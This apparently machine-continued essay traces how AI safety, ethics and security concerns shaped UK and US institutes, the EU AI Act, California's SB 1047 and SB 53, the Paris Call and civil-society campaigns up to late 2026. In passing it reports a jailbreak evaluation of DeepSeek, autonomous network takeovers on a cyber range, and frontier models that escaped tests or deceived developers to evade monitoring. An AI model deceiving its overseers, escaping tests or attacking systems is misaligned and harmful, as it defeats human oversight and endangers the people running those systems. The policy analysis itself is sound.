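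A few months later, the Alignment Project, which the institute leads, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI is therefore helping to pay for research organised by an institute that tests its models. The research belongs to AI safety. A proof about how to supervise a superhuman model might not involve the attackers that security specialists look for or the affected groups that ethics researchers look for.

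The institute's work on persuasion is harder to assign to one community. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which its researchers published with colleagues at Oxford in June 2026, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Security specialists would think of foreign governments and fraudsters who could use such a system. Safety researchers would think of a model that talks its operators out of switching it off. The loss of individual autonomy is a typical concern of AI ethics, and in 2023 the government had listed persuasion next to bias. The institute probably kept studying persuasion after it was renamed because persuasion is easy to describe as a threat from an adversary. An ethics researcher would also ask who is easiest to persuade and whether people know they are talking to an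 AI.

Of the institute's work, its cyber tests best fit the new name. In April 2026, its staff found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any other model they had tested. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) mentions this finding as background to a letter from two ministers. In that letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), Kendall and Jarvis warned companies that new models were becoming able to do work that once required a few highly skilled criminals.

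On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which AI models practise attacks. The designers had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the designers had intended.

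A security professional would recognise this as a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The test would also interest safety researchers, because a model that can take over a network unaided might be hard to contain. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The test has little to do with the central questions of AI ethics, although a successful attack on a benefits office would hurt the people who depend on it.

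### The American institute

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed the safety community's term "AI safety" and the ethics community's terms "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

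On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He kept the voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and made security the centre's main job, telling it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on dangers from foreign AI.

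In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the centre used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. American officials were therefore still measuring bias, but of a kind relevant to national security.

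Loss of control also remained a concern for the centre. When it asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents, it included the danger that a model pursues the wrong objective with no attacker involved. This presented a central worry of AI safety as a security problem. But the British institute has done far more public work on alignment and has kept a separate team for it.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

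The international summits changed their names as well. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone considers the change from Bletchley to Paris the best illustration of how quickly politicians' interest in safety can fade.

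Security did not replace safety in the summits' language. The final statement in Paris was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which is closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national safety. Three days later, Kyle renamed the institute. The Delhi organisers chose "People, Planet and Progress" as guiding themes and made "Safe and Trusted AI" one of seven areas of work.

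The summit statement included some language about ethics in the same week that the British institute dropped such language. It is doubtful that ethics gained anything else, since a summit statement doesn't fund any jobs. The summits' names are a poor guide to what officials did there, since the British government chose the Delhi summit, which didn't have "safety" in its name, to announce new money for alignment.

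### Did security displace ethics, or shelter safety?

One reading of the British case is that security displaced ethics. This is right for bias, and the change of partners supports it. In 2023 the government planned to build on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other academic programmes on responsible AI. In 2025 it listed as partners the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which will bring different problems to the institute. Ethics lost a place on the institute's agenda, but there is no evidence that a working ethics programme lost staff or money to security. A count of the bias tests the institute ran before 2025 would show how much it gave up.

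According to the second reading, the word "security" protected safety work from politicians who disliked the word "safety". Every government accepts a duty to defend its citizens, whatever it thinks of regulation, and Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. "Safety" had become more partisan, and the Center for AI Policy observed that some people now took it to include emotional harm. The Center also noted that Chinese uses a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so Chinese speakers rarely have to choose between them.

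Whittlestone recommends a similar strategy, though she doesn't discuss the renaming. When governments lose interest in AI safety, she thinks its advocates should look for policies that also serve other goals. Her example is government testing of AI, which also appeals to people concerned with national security. She insists that the second goal must be genuine. The institute meets that condition, since its cyber tests are useful even to people who aren't worried about superintelligence.

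Events after February 2025 fit this reading but don't prove that the new name caused them. Labour had never shown Vance's hostility to AI safety and might have funded the same alignment research under the old name. The strongest evidence would be a record of officials who wanted to cut that work and changed their minds because it now counted as security. Without such a record, the safest conclusion is that the new name did no visible harm to alignment research.

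The third reading, Kyle's own, is that little changed except the label. This is true of most of the table above, but not of bias, and it understates the importance of the new criminal misuse team and the closer ties with defence. The institute's official mission is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

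By late 2026 British politicians had stopped avoiding the word "safety". On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors warned the prime minister about loss of control over AI in a letter, published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that they also said current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

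Burnham responded with a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes the G20 countries will agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good, but not discrimination.

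## Laws and policy texts: which community's concerns were written in

Burnham's compact is only a plan, but governments have finished several other texts on AI since 2023. The European Union's AI Act contains duties on discrimination, dangerous models and attacks. American texts since 2025 and the international declarations of late 2026 deal mainly with frontier models and attackers, and much less with discrimination.

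A clause can address a community's concern even if that community didn't persuade lawmakers to include it. A rule against biased hiring software, for example, could come from ethics researchers, trade unions or an older law against discrimination. Signs of influence include a campaign that came before the clause, a change between drafts, and wording that only one community used.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

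The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules while most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and voluntary recommendations. The EU had begun with guidelines too, when the Commission's expert group on AI published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019. They included fairness, human oversight and technical robustness, which covered resistance to attack. Jaan Tallinn, an AI safety donor, was a member of the group.

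Much of this became law in the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the 2024 text in a database of AI laws, contains four articles that matter most here:

- *Risk management (Article 9).* The developer must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- *Data (Article 10).* The developer must look for biases in the data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them.
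- *Human oversight (Article 14).* The people in charge must be able to overrule the system or stop it.
- *Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).* The system must cope with errors and withstand attacks such as poisoned training data.

The core of all four was in the Commission's draft, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could become their next training data. The article therefore includes a concern of each community, though in separate paragraphs that a company could assign to separate teams.

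The Act's definition of a "serious incident" brings the communities' concerns closer together. It covers deaths, serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and developers must report all of these through the same procedure.

The Act also addresses the dilemma of the electricity company with a list of Kurdish-speaking customers. A developer may use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, if there is no other way to find and correct bias. The developer must keep the data secure, share it with nobody and delete it after correcting the bias.

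The European Commission's first draft of the European Union's AI Act didn't require organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. In November 2021 over a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, asked for such a duty. The European Parliament added one in 2023, and a narrower version became Article 27 of the final Act (2024). It applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance software, but not to an ordinary private employer that ranks applicants with AI. This is good evidence that the ethics community influenced the Act, because the duty was added after a campaign for it.

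Parliament also added bans on indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet and on software that infers employees' emotions. It wanted to ban police use of live facial recognition in public places, but the final text permits it for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so states can avoid its rules by invoking security.

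### Duties for the most capable models

The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, argued from 2021 that it should include them. The EU's member governments added some in their joint position of December 2022, and Parliament went further in the position it endorsed on 14 June 2023 (date from europeansources.info).

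Parliament wanted developers of such models to achieve appropriate levels of "corrigibility", among other qualities. Safety researchers had introduced this word for AI that lets people correct it or switch it off, and Roytburg and Miller used it as one of their terms for identifying safety papers. Its appearance in a parliamentary text is a better sign of the safety community's influence than a general reference to risk. The word was dropped during the negotiations with governments.

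But ethics researchers also pressed for rules on these models. In April 2023, weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, the AI Now Institute, Gebru and others published a brief against leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. They feared that developers would use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to their customers. The two sides wanted the same models regulated for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended.

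In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the European Union's AI Act. A month later, negotiators compromised by reserving the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act (2024) presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the Future of Life Institute runs.

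These duties combine safety and security, and formally they also include ethics. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and the preamble's examples of such risk range from models copying themselves to harmful bias and discrimination.

Governments would probably have insisted on the police exceptions for facial recognition even without a dispute over the rules for models. The Commission's 2021 draft already contained similar exceptions, and governments had defended them long before anyone argued about frontier models. If there was a trade between the communities, it most likely happened in the final negotiations, when the same people settled both issues within three days. Parliament might have given way on facial recognition to save the rules for models.

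### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a developer should assess systemic risk, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice. The code was published in July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and "Safety and Security". The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on it.

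Companies that sign this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also protect unreleased models from theft. Safety and security are hard to separate here because each company must cover all of this in one framework and report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

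Discrimination became less important during drafting. The drafts of late 2024 included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signer had to assess. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. In the final version, signers still have to think about fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination isn't one of the four risks they must all assess.

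The legal argument for this change is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a strong one. On this view, discrimination belongs under the high-risk rules. That is reassuring only if those rules apply, and lawmakers have since delayed them.

Most of the leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, avoiding the commitments on copyright, a subject that Gebru and her colleagues had raised in 2023.

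### What the digital omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 40 executives of European companies asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models for two years. In November the Commission proposed to delay only the high-risk rules, as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws. According to Euronews (2025), the delay would cover, for example, software that analyses CVs, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications. The AI part of the package became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

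| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

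Lawmakers therefore delayed the main rights-based duties and left the duties for frontier models in place. But they delayed whole sections of the Act, so the requirements for a stop button and for protection against poisoned data were postponed along with the bias checks and fundamental rights assessments. The delay applied to some kinds of AI system and not others, and the ethics community lost most because its concerns are concentrated in the rules for the kinds that were delayed.

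In the preamble, the European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards for high-risk systems and to the many countries that had not set up supervisory authorities. Developers of frontier models already had the Code of Practice, and their duties had begun to apply before the Commission proposed the omnibus. These duties also affect a handful of companies, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands. These factors could explain the delay without the safety community having gained at the expense of ethics, and the omnibus didn't make the frontier duties stricter.

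Some systems may avoid the high-risk rules for longer than the new dates suggest. A developer that lawfully sells a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The Act already had this exemption, but the later start gives companies more time to qualify for it.

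The ethics side also gained from the omnibus, which extends the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias to many more developers and to organisations that use AI. It bans systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban on "nudification" apps a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban, although they thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act.

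From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they only have to support their staff's learning. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, overlooks this when it concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back.

The omnibus also changes who supervises AI systems. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will usually supervise both. The same officials could then ask whether the model helps attackers and whether the tool discriminates. This is a form of integration, though it depends on the office hiring people who can judge both issues.

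### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had separate sections for most of the three communities' concerns. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about their red-team tests and how they protected the models from theft. Other sections covered attacks on infrastructure and AI that might help someone make a biological weapon. The order also told departments to prevent discrimination in public benefits, housing and hiring by federal contractors. It addressed these concerns side by side without merging them, since different departments handled them and each could have done its part without the others.

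Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, which removed all three communities' concerns at once. The parts his government restored show its priorities more clearly than the revocation does. Three days later he ordered officials to write an action plan and declared that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

The plan, published in July 2025, proposed a centre where companies could share information about AI-related security threats. It also recommended government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and research on interpretability, control and robustness, all familiar subjects in AI safety. But it recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guide to managing AI risks. Unlike the reporting rule in Biden's order,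 these recommendations don't bind companies.

The plan brought back safety and security concerns in a weaker form and rejected much of the ethics community's agenda outright. Trump's officials would probably have dropped the civil-rights sections even if nobody had worried about loss of control, so this was hardly a trade between communities, and neither were the cancelled research grants.

Some protections for individuals survived. Under Biden, the White House budget office had set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, with one category for systems that affect people's rights and another for systems that affect their safety. In April 2025 Trump's budget office combined the two into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test these systems before using them and assess their effects. This is one of the few American examples of a single duty that covers both ethics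 and safety concerns, although "safety" here mostly means ordinary physical harm.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

A later president could revoke Biden's order in a day because no legislature had passed it. In California, Senator Scott Wiener tried to write rules for frontier models into state law. His first bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and very costly cyberattacks, protect the models from theft, be able to shut them down, and hire independent auditors every year. The bill closely combined safety and security but didn't address discrimination.

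Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked Governor Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

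Organisations close to AI ethics did not all take the same side. Mozilla, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, and Hugging Face, which employs several ethics researchers, worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for promoting "human-centred" AI, also opposed the bill. Their main objection was to the burden on people who share and adapt models, rather than that extinction is a distraction.

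Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024 came closer to the ethics community's usual arguments. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would not have covered a small model that decides who gets medical treatment. But California didn't replace SB 1047 with a law on such decisions, so the veto supported the ethics community's argument without writing its concerns into law.

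Newsom then asked Li and two other experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener built SB 53 on similar ideas, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It leaves out SB 1047's annual audits and shutdown requirement. Encode, a youth group, sponsored both bills. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while industry associations, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

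Under SB 53, developers must report incidents such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, or a model theft that leads to death or injury. A breach of anti-discrimination law doesn't count as a reportable incident, although it does in the EU. SB 53 therefore merges safety and security concerns but leaves ethics to other rules.

Two days after Newsom signed SB 53, state regulations took effect that apply California's employment discrimination law to automated decisions, so job applicants ranked by a chatbot had legal protection. Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill that trade unions had promoted to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He considered its restrictions too broad. He could have signed both bills, and nothing in his stated reasons suggests that signing SB 53 led him to veto SB 7.

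### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has no legal force, but governments commissioned it so that they could start from the same evidence. Bengio leads the experts who write it, 96 of them for the first edition in January 2025. Critics complained that the first edition neglected fairness. They could reasonably object to the emphasis, but the report did cover the subject. A section on bias described how general-purpose AI can disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age or disability, and other sections covered privacy, copyright, the environment and the unequal distribution of AI research between countries.

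The complaint fits the second edition, of February 2026, much better. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. The edition has sections on criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. Bias no longer has a section, though the edition discusses the separate problem of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The ethics community's concerns remain in the parts on jobs, autonomy and sexual deepfakes, which mostly harm women and children.

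Security stayed in the report because cyberattacks are among the abilities that have advanced fastest. The report therefore covers both safety and security, in separate sections, and includes ethics where a new ability creates a new harm. That rule is defensible for a report about frontier AI, but it means that discrimination can be left out because it is no longer new, even if it is as common as before.

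### The Paris Call

By the autumn of 2026, frontier models had escaped tests and broken into real systems, and governments responded with two declarations. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and perhaps a new international body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also wanted to keep AI from widening the gap between nations that benefit from it and those that don't. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign.

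France then organised its own declaration, which companies could sign too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It is to focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on the risks of models that are misaligned or escape control. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control and to let independent experts evaluate them "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This is weaker than the mandatory testing in September's declaration, which may be why Britain, France and Japan all signed.

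The Paris Call merges safety and security more fully than the other texts do. The signers want early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and some recent incidents would count as both, since a model may break out of a test by hacking. But the text never mentions bias, discrimination or human rights, so a job applicant who suspects that software rejected her unfairly could not rely on it. It uses words familiar from AI ethics, such as "accountability", but applies them to large-scale damage.

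The list of supporters has a similar balance. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names four civil-society signers, none of them an ethics organisation: Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. It also lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's later list has nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification, which safety researchers have long worked on in connection with treaties.

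Safety advocates were not satisfied either. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration "lacks teeth", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, China and the United States did not join it.

### The texts compared

| Text | Legal force | Safety | Ethics | Security | How the concerns relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
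| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding, delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Human oversight, robustness | Bias checks, rights assessments | Resistance to attacks | Mostly added, merged in incident reports |
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Binding since August 2025 | Evaluation and reduction of risk | Within the definition of systemic risk | Adversarial testing, protection of the model | Merged |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security | Voluntary | Loss of control | Manipulation; discrimination no longer compulsory | Cyberattacks, theft of models | Safety and security merged, ethics reduced |
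| US executive order, 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Reports of red-team tests | Civil rights, workers, privacy | Infrastructure, theft of models | Added |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Recommendations | Control and interpretability research | Diversity and misinformation to be removed from guidance | Information sharing, tests for attacks | Safety and security added, ethics largely rejected |
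| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Shutdown, audits | None on discrimination | Theft of models, cyberattacks | Safety and security merged |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Published risk frameworks, incident reports | None on discrimination | Protection of unreleased models | Safety and security merged |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | None | Loss of control, reliability | Jobs, autonomy, deepfakes | Cyberattacks | Added, with bias losing its section |
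| Paris Call, 2026 | Voluntary | Misalignment, shutdown | None on discrimination | Cyberattacks, weapons | Safety and security merged |

The Code of Practice is the clearest case of one concern giving way while others stayed. Over successive drafts, discrimination moved off the compulsory list. The drafts don't show that safety or security experts caused this. Companies wanted fewer duties, and the Act's definition gave the drafters a reason to leave discrimination out.

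Counting the table's cells would also be a misleading way to find the most influential community. Security appears in every row, but much of it comes from cybersecurity, an old profession with its own laws. Under the omnibus, for instance, a product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap, so the AI security community did not have to argue for those requirements again. Similarly, fundamental rights are in the AI Act partly because the EU's Charter already protects them. This helps explain why ethics, despite its small private funding, has fared better in the Act than in American texts.

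Influence is easier to see where lawmakers added something that wasn't in the draft. Two examples are the duty to assess fundamental rights and Parliament's short-lived requirement of corrigibility. The duty to assess fundamental rights survived in a narrower form and will apply from December 2027.

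## The campaign coalitions of 2025 and 2026

In 2023, ethics researchers wrote replies to the safety advocates' open letters. In the autumn of 2025, members of both communities began to sign the same statements, together with trade unions, churches and parents' groups, but security professionals hardly took part.

### Two calls in the autumn of 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came first. The French safety group CeSIA, the think tank The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 prominent people signed. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", which are things no AI system may do and no one may use AI for. The organisers' examples included mass surveillance and AI that copies itself. Red lines suit a coalition well because its members can agree to forbid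 both without settling which is more dangerous.

They have suited governments less well. Three months before the deadline, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect were still urging governments to open negotiations on international limits, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers want a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* also names as signers Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. Much of the institute's money comes from cryptocurrency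 donated in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum.

The extinction statement of 2023 mentioned only one harm from AI. Signers of the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence warned of mass unemployment, lost freedom and dignity, loss of control and threats to national security, and some also warned of extinction, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The condition of public consent also resembles the ethics researchers' demand in 2023 that the people AI affects should have a say. But a ban on superintelligence would not help job applicants rejected by existing hiring software.

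Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast. He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which is a fair reading of the first condition. The second condition, public consent, is harder to apply because the signers didn't specify who would measure it or how.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered a broader group in New Orleans to ratify a declaration drafted at several workshops. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty, and companies' accountability.

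The supporters repeat the demand to prohibit superintelligence. They want powerful systems to have an off-switch, and they oppose designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown. They also want to prevent AI monopolies, share AI's benefits broadly, and have chatbots tested before release to see whether they make users more suicidal. They say that people should be able to delete their personal data from training sets, and that executives responsible for catastrophic harm should face criminal penalties.

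None of the principles mentions discrimination or bias, the subjects AI ethics became known for, or covers protecting models from hackers or thieves. A clause on discrimination might have divided the supporters, who include progressive and conservative groups, but its absence doesn't show that anyone at the workshops objected to one.

The Future of Life Institute also paid for publicity. Its *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced that a related advertising campaign in five American states would spend up to $8 million, as much as Humanity AI's first round of grants. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published on the declaration's website, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. These results are compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that warnings of extinction are a weak way to move people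 to act, since voters can approve of principles in a poll without ever calling a senator about them.

### A permanent coalition

Some of the declaration's supporters later founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, a businessman whose Project Liberty wants people to control their own data. Both organisations have seats on the steering committee, along with Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

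Omidyar Network co-chairs Humanity AI, which funds several leading ethics organisations, and now also helps to run a coalition with one of the best-known safety organisations. Running a coalition together is a closer tie than signing the same statement. The coalition's members include AI Safety Asia, the Atlantic Council and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on human rights and democratic values.

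The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, develop campaign messages, create demand for better AI products and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China. It also wants to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Members may find this goal the hardest to agree on, because openness and safety can conflict, and they would need to decide which models should stay closed. Mozilla and Hugging Face worried that SB 1047 would burden open-source developers, while many safety researchers fear that nobody could recall a dangerous model once its developer had published it.

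### Rights groups call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, civil society organisations and experts demanded an immediate worldwide moratorium on building, releasing and selling frontier AI. The demand had more than 60 supporters, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. One was the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, which joined with other members of IFEX, a network that defends free expression.

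Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signers want governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty and investors to stop financing frontier AI. The moratorium would continue until five conditions were met:

- *Independent certification.* Assessors must check advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, including whether people can contain them and shut them down.
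- *Transparency.* Companies must disclose serious incidents, failed tests, and how much they spend on safety and on development.
- *Due diligence.* They must prevent human rights abuses and environmental damage throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives.
- *Banned capabilities.* Governments must prohibit whatever nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself too fast for people to contain.
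- *Critical sectors.* Strict controls must apply to AI in fields such as health and finance.

These demands go much further than the six-month pause in training that ethics researchers criticised in 2023. The rights groups want to stop sales as well as training, with no time limit.

They also asked for more than many safety groups did. Five days earlier, in the statement AI Safety Connect published, 22 organisations had asked governments to limit AI that improves itself, enforce safety rules, give auditors real access and prepare for emergencies. Most of the 22, which included IASEAI, work on AI safety.

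The rights groups used warnings from inside the industry to support their own demands, calling AI developers' acceptance of a slowdown "a significant admission". *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". Fortune (2026) reported that the people behind the letter wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify and that bound every company at the same time.

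This looks like symbiosis, because rights groups could now quote insiders in favour of the binding rules they had wanted for years. But the employees' warnings have so far only strengthened the groups' argument. Governments have not imposed a moratorium, so it is too early to say that the warnings gained the groups anything more.

The signers said "the harms are already here" and listed fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. Rights groups had campaigned on some of these separately. In June, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* warned that AI in military targeting makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. By September, some human rights advocates were also using language that had once irritated ethics researchers. The Business and Human Rights Centre's opinion piece *A global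 moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*, for example, appeared the day after the moratorium call.

### Who signed

By May 2026 the Pro-Human AI Declaration listed about 300 organisations. Many of the later names are small businesses, such as a tutoring firm and a sports photography website, so the table covers the first 50, which include nearly all the large organisations. It sorts each by its main purpose:

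- *Safety* means loss of control or catastrophe.
- *Ethics and rights* means rights, privacy, democracy or holding companies to account.
- *Security* means protection from attackers.
- *Labour* and *faith* cover unions and religious groups.
- *Other* covers the rest, including parents' groups.

The last column applies the same rule to the eight fields in which the signers of the September call say they work.

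| Group | First 50 organisations on the declaration | Examples | Fields of the September signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI | 0 |
| Ethics and rights | 14 | Public Citizen, Center for Humane Technology | 5: digital rights, corporate accountability, gender justice, racial justice, civil liberties |
| Security | 0 | None | 0 |
| Labour | 3 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | 1: labour rights |
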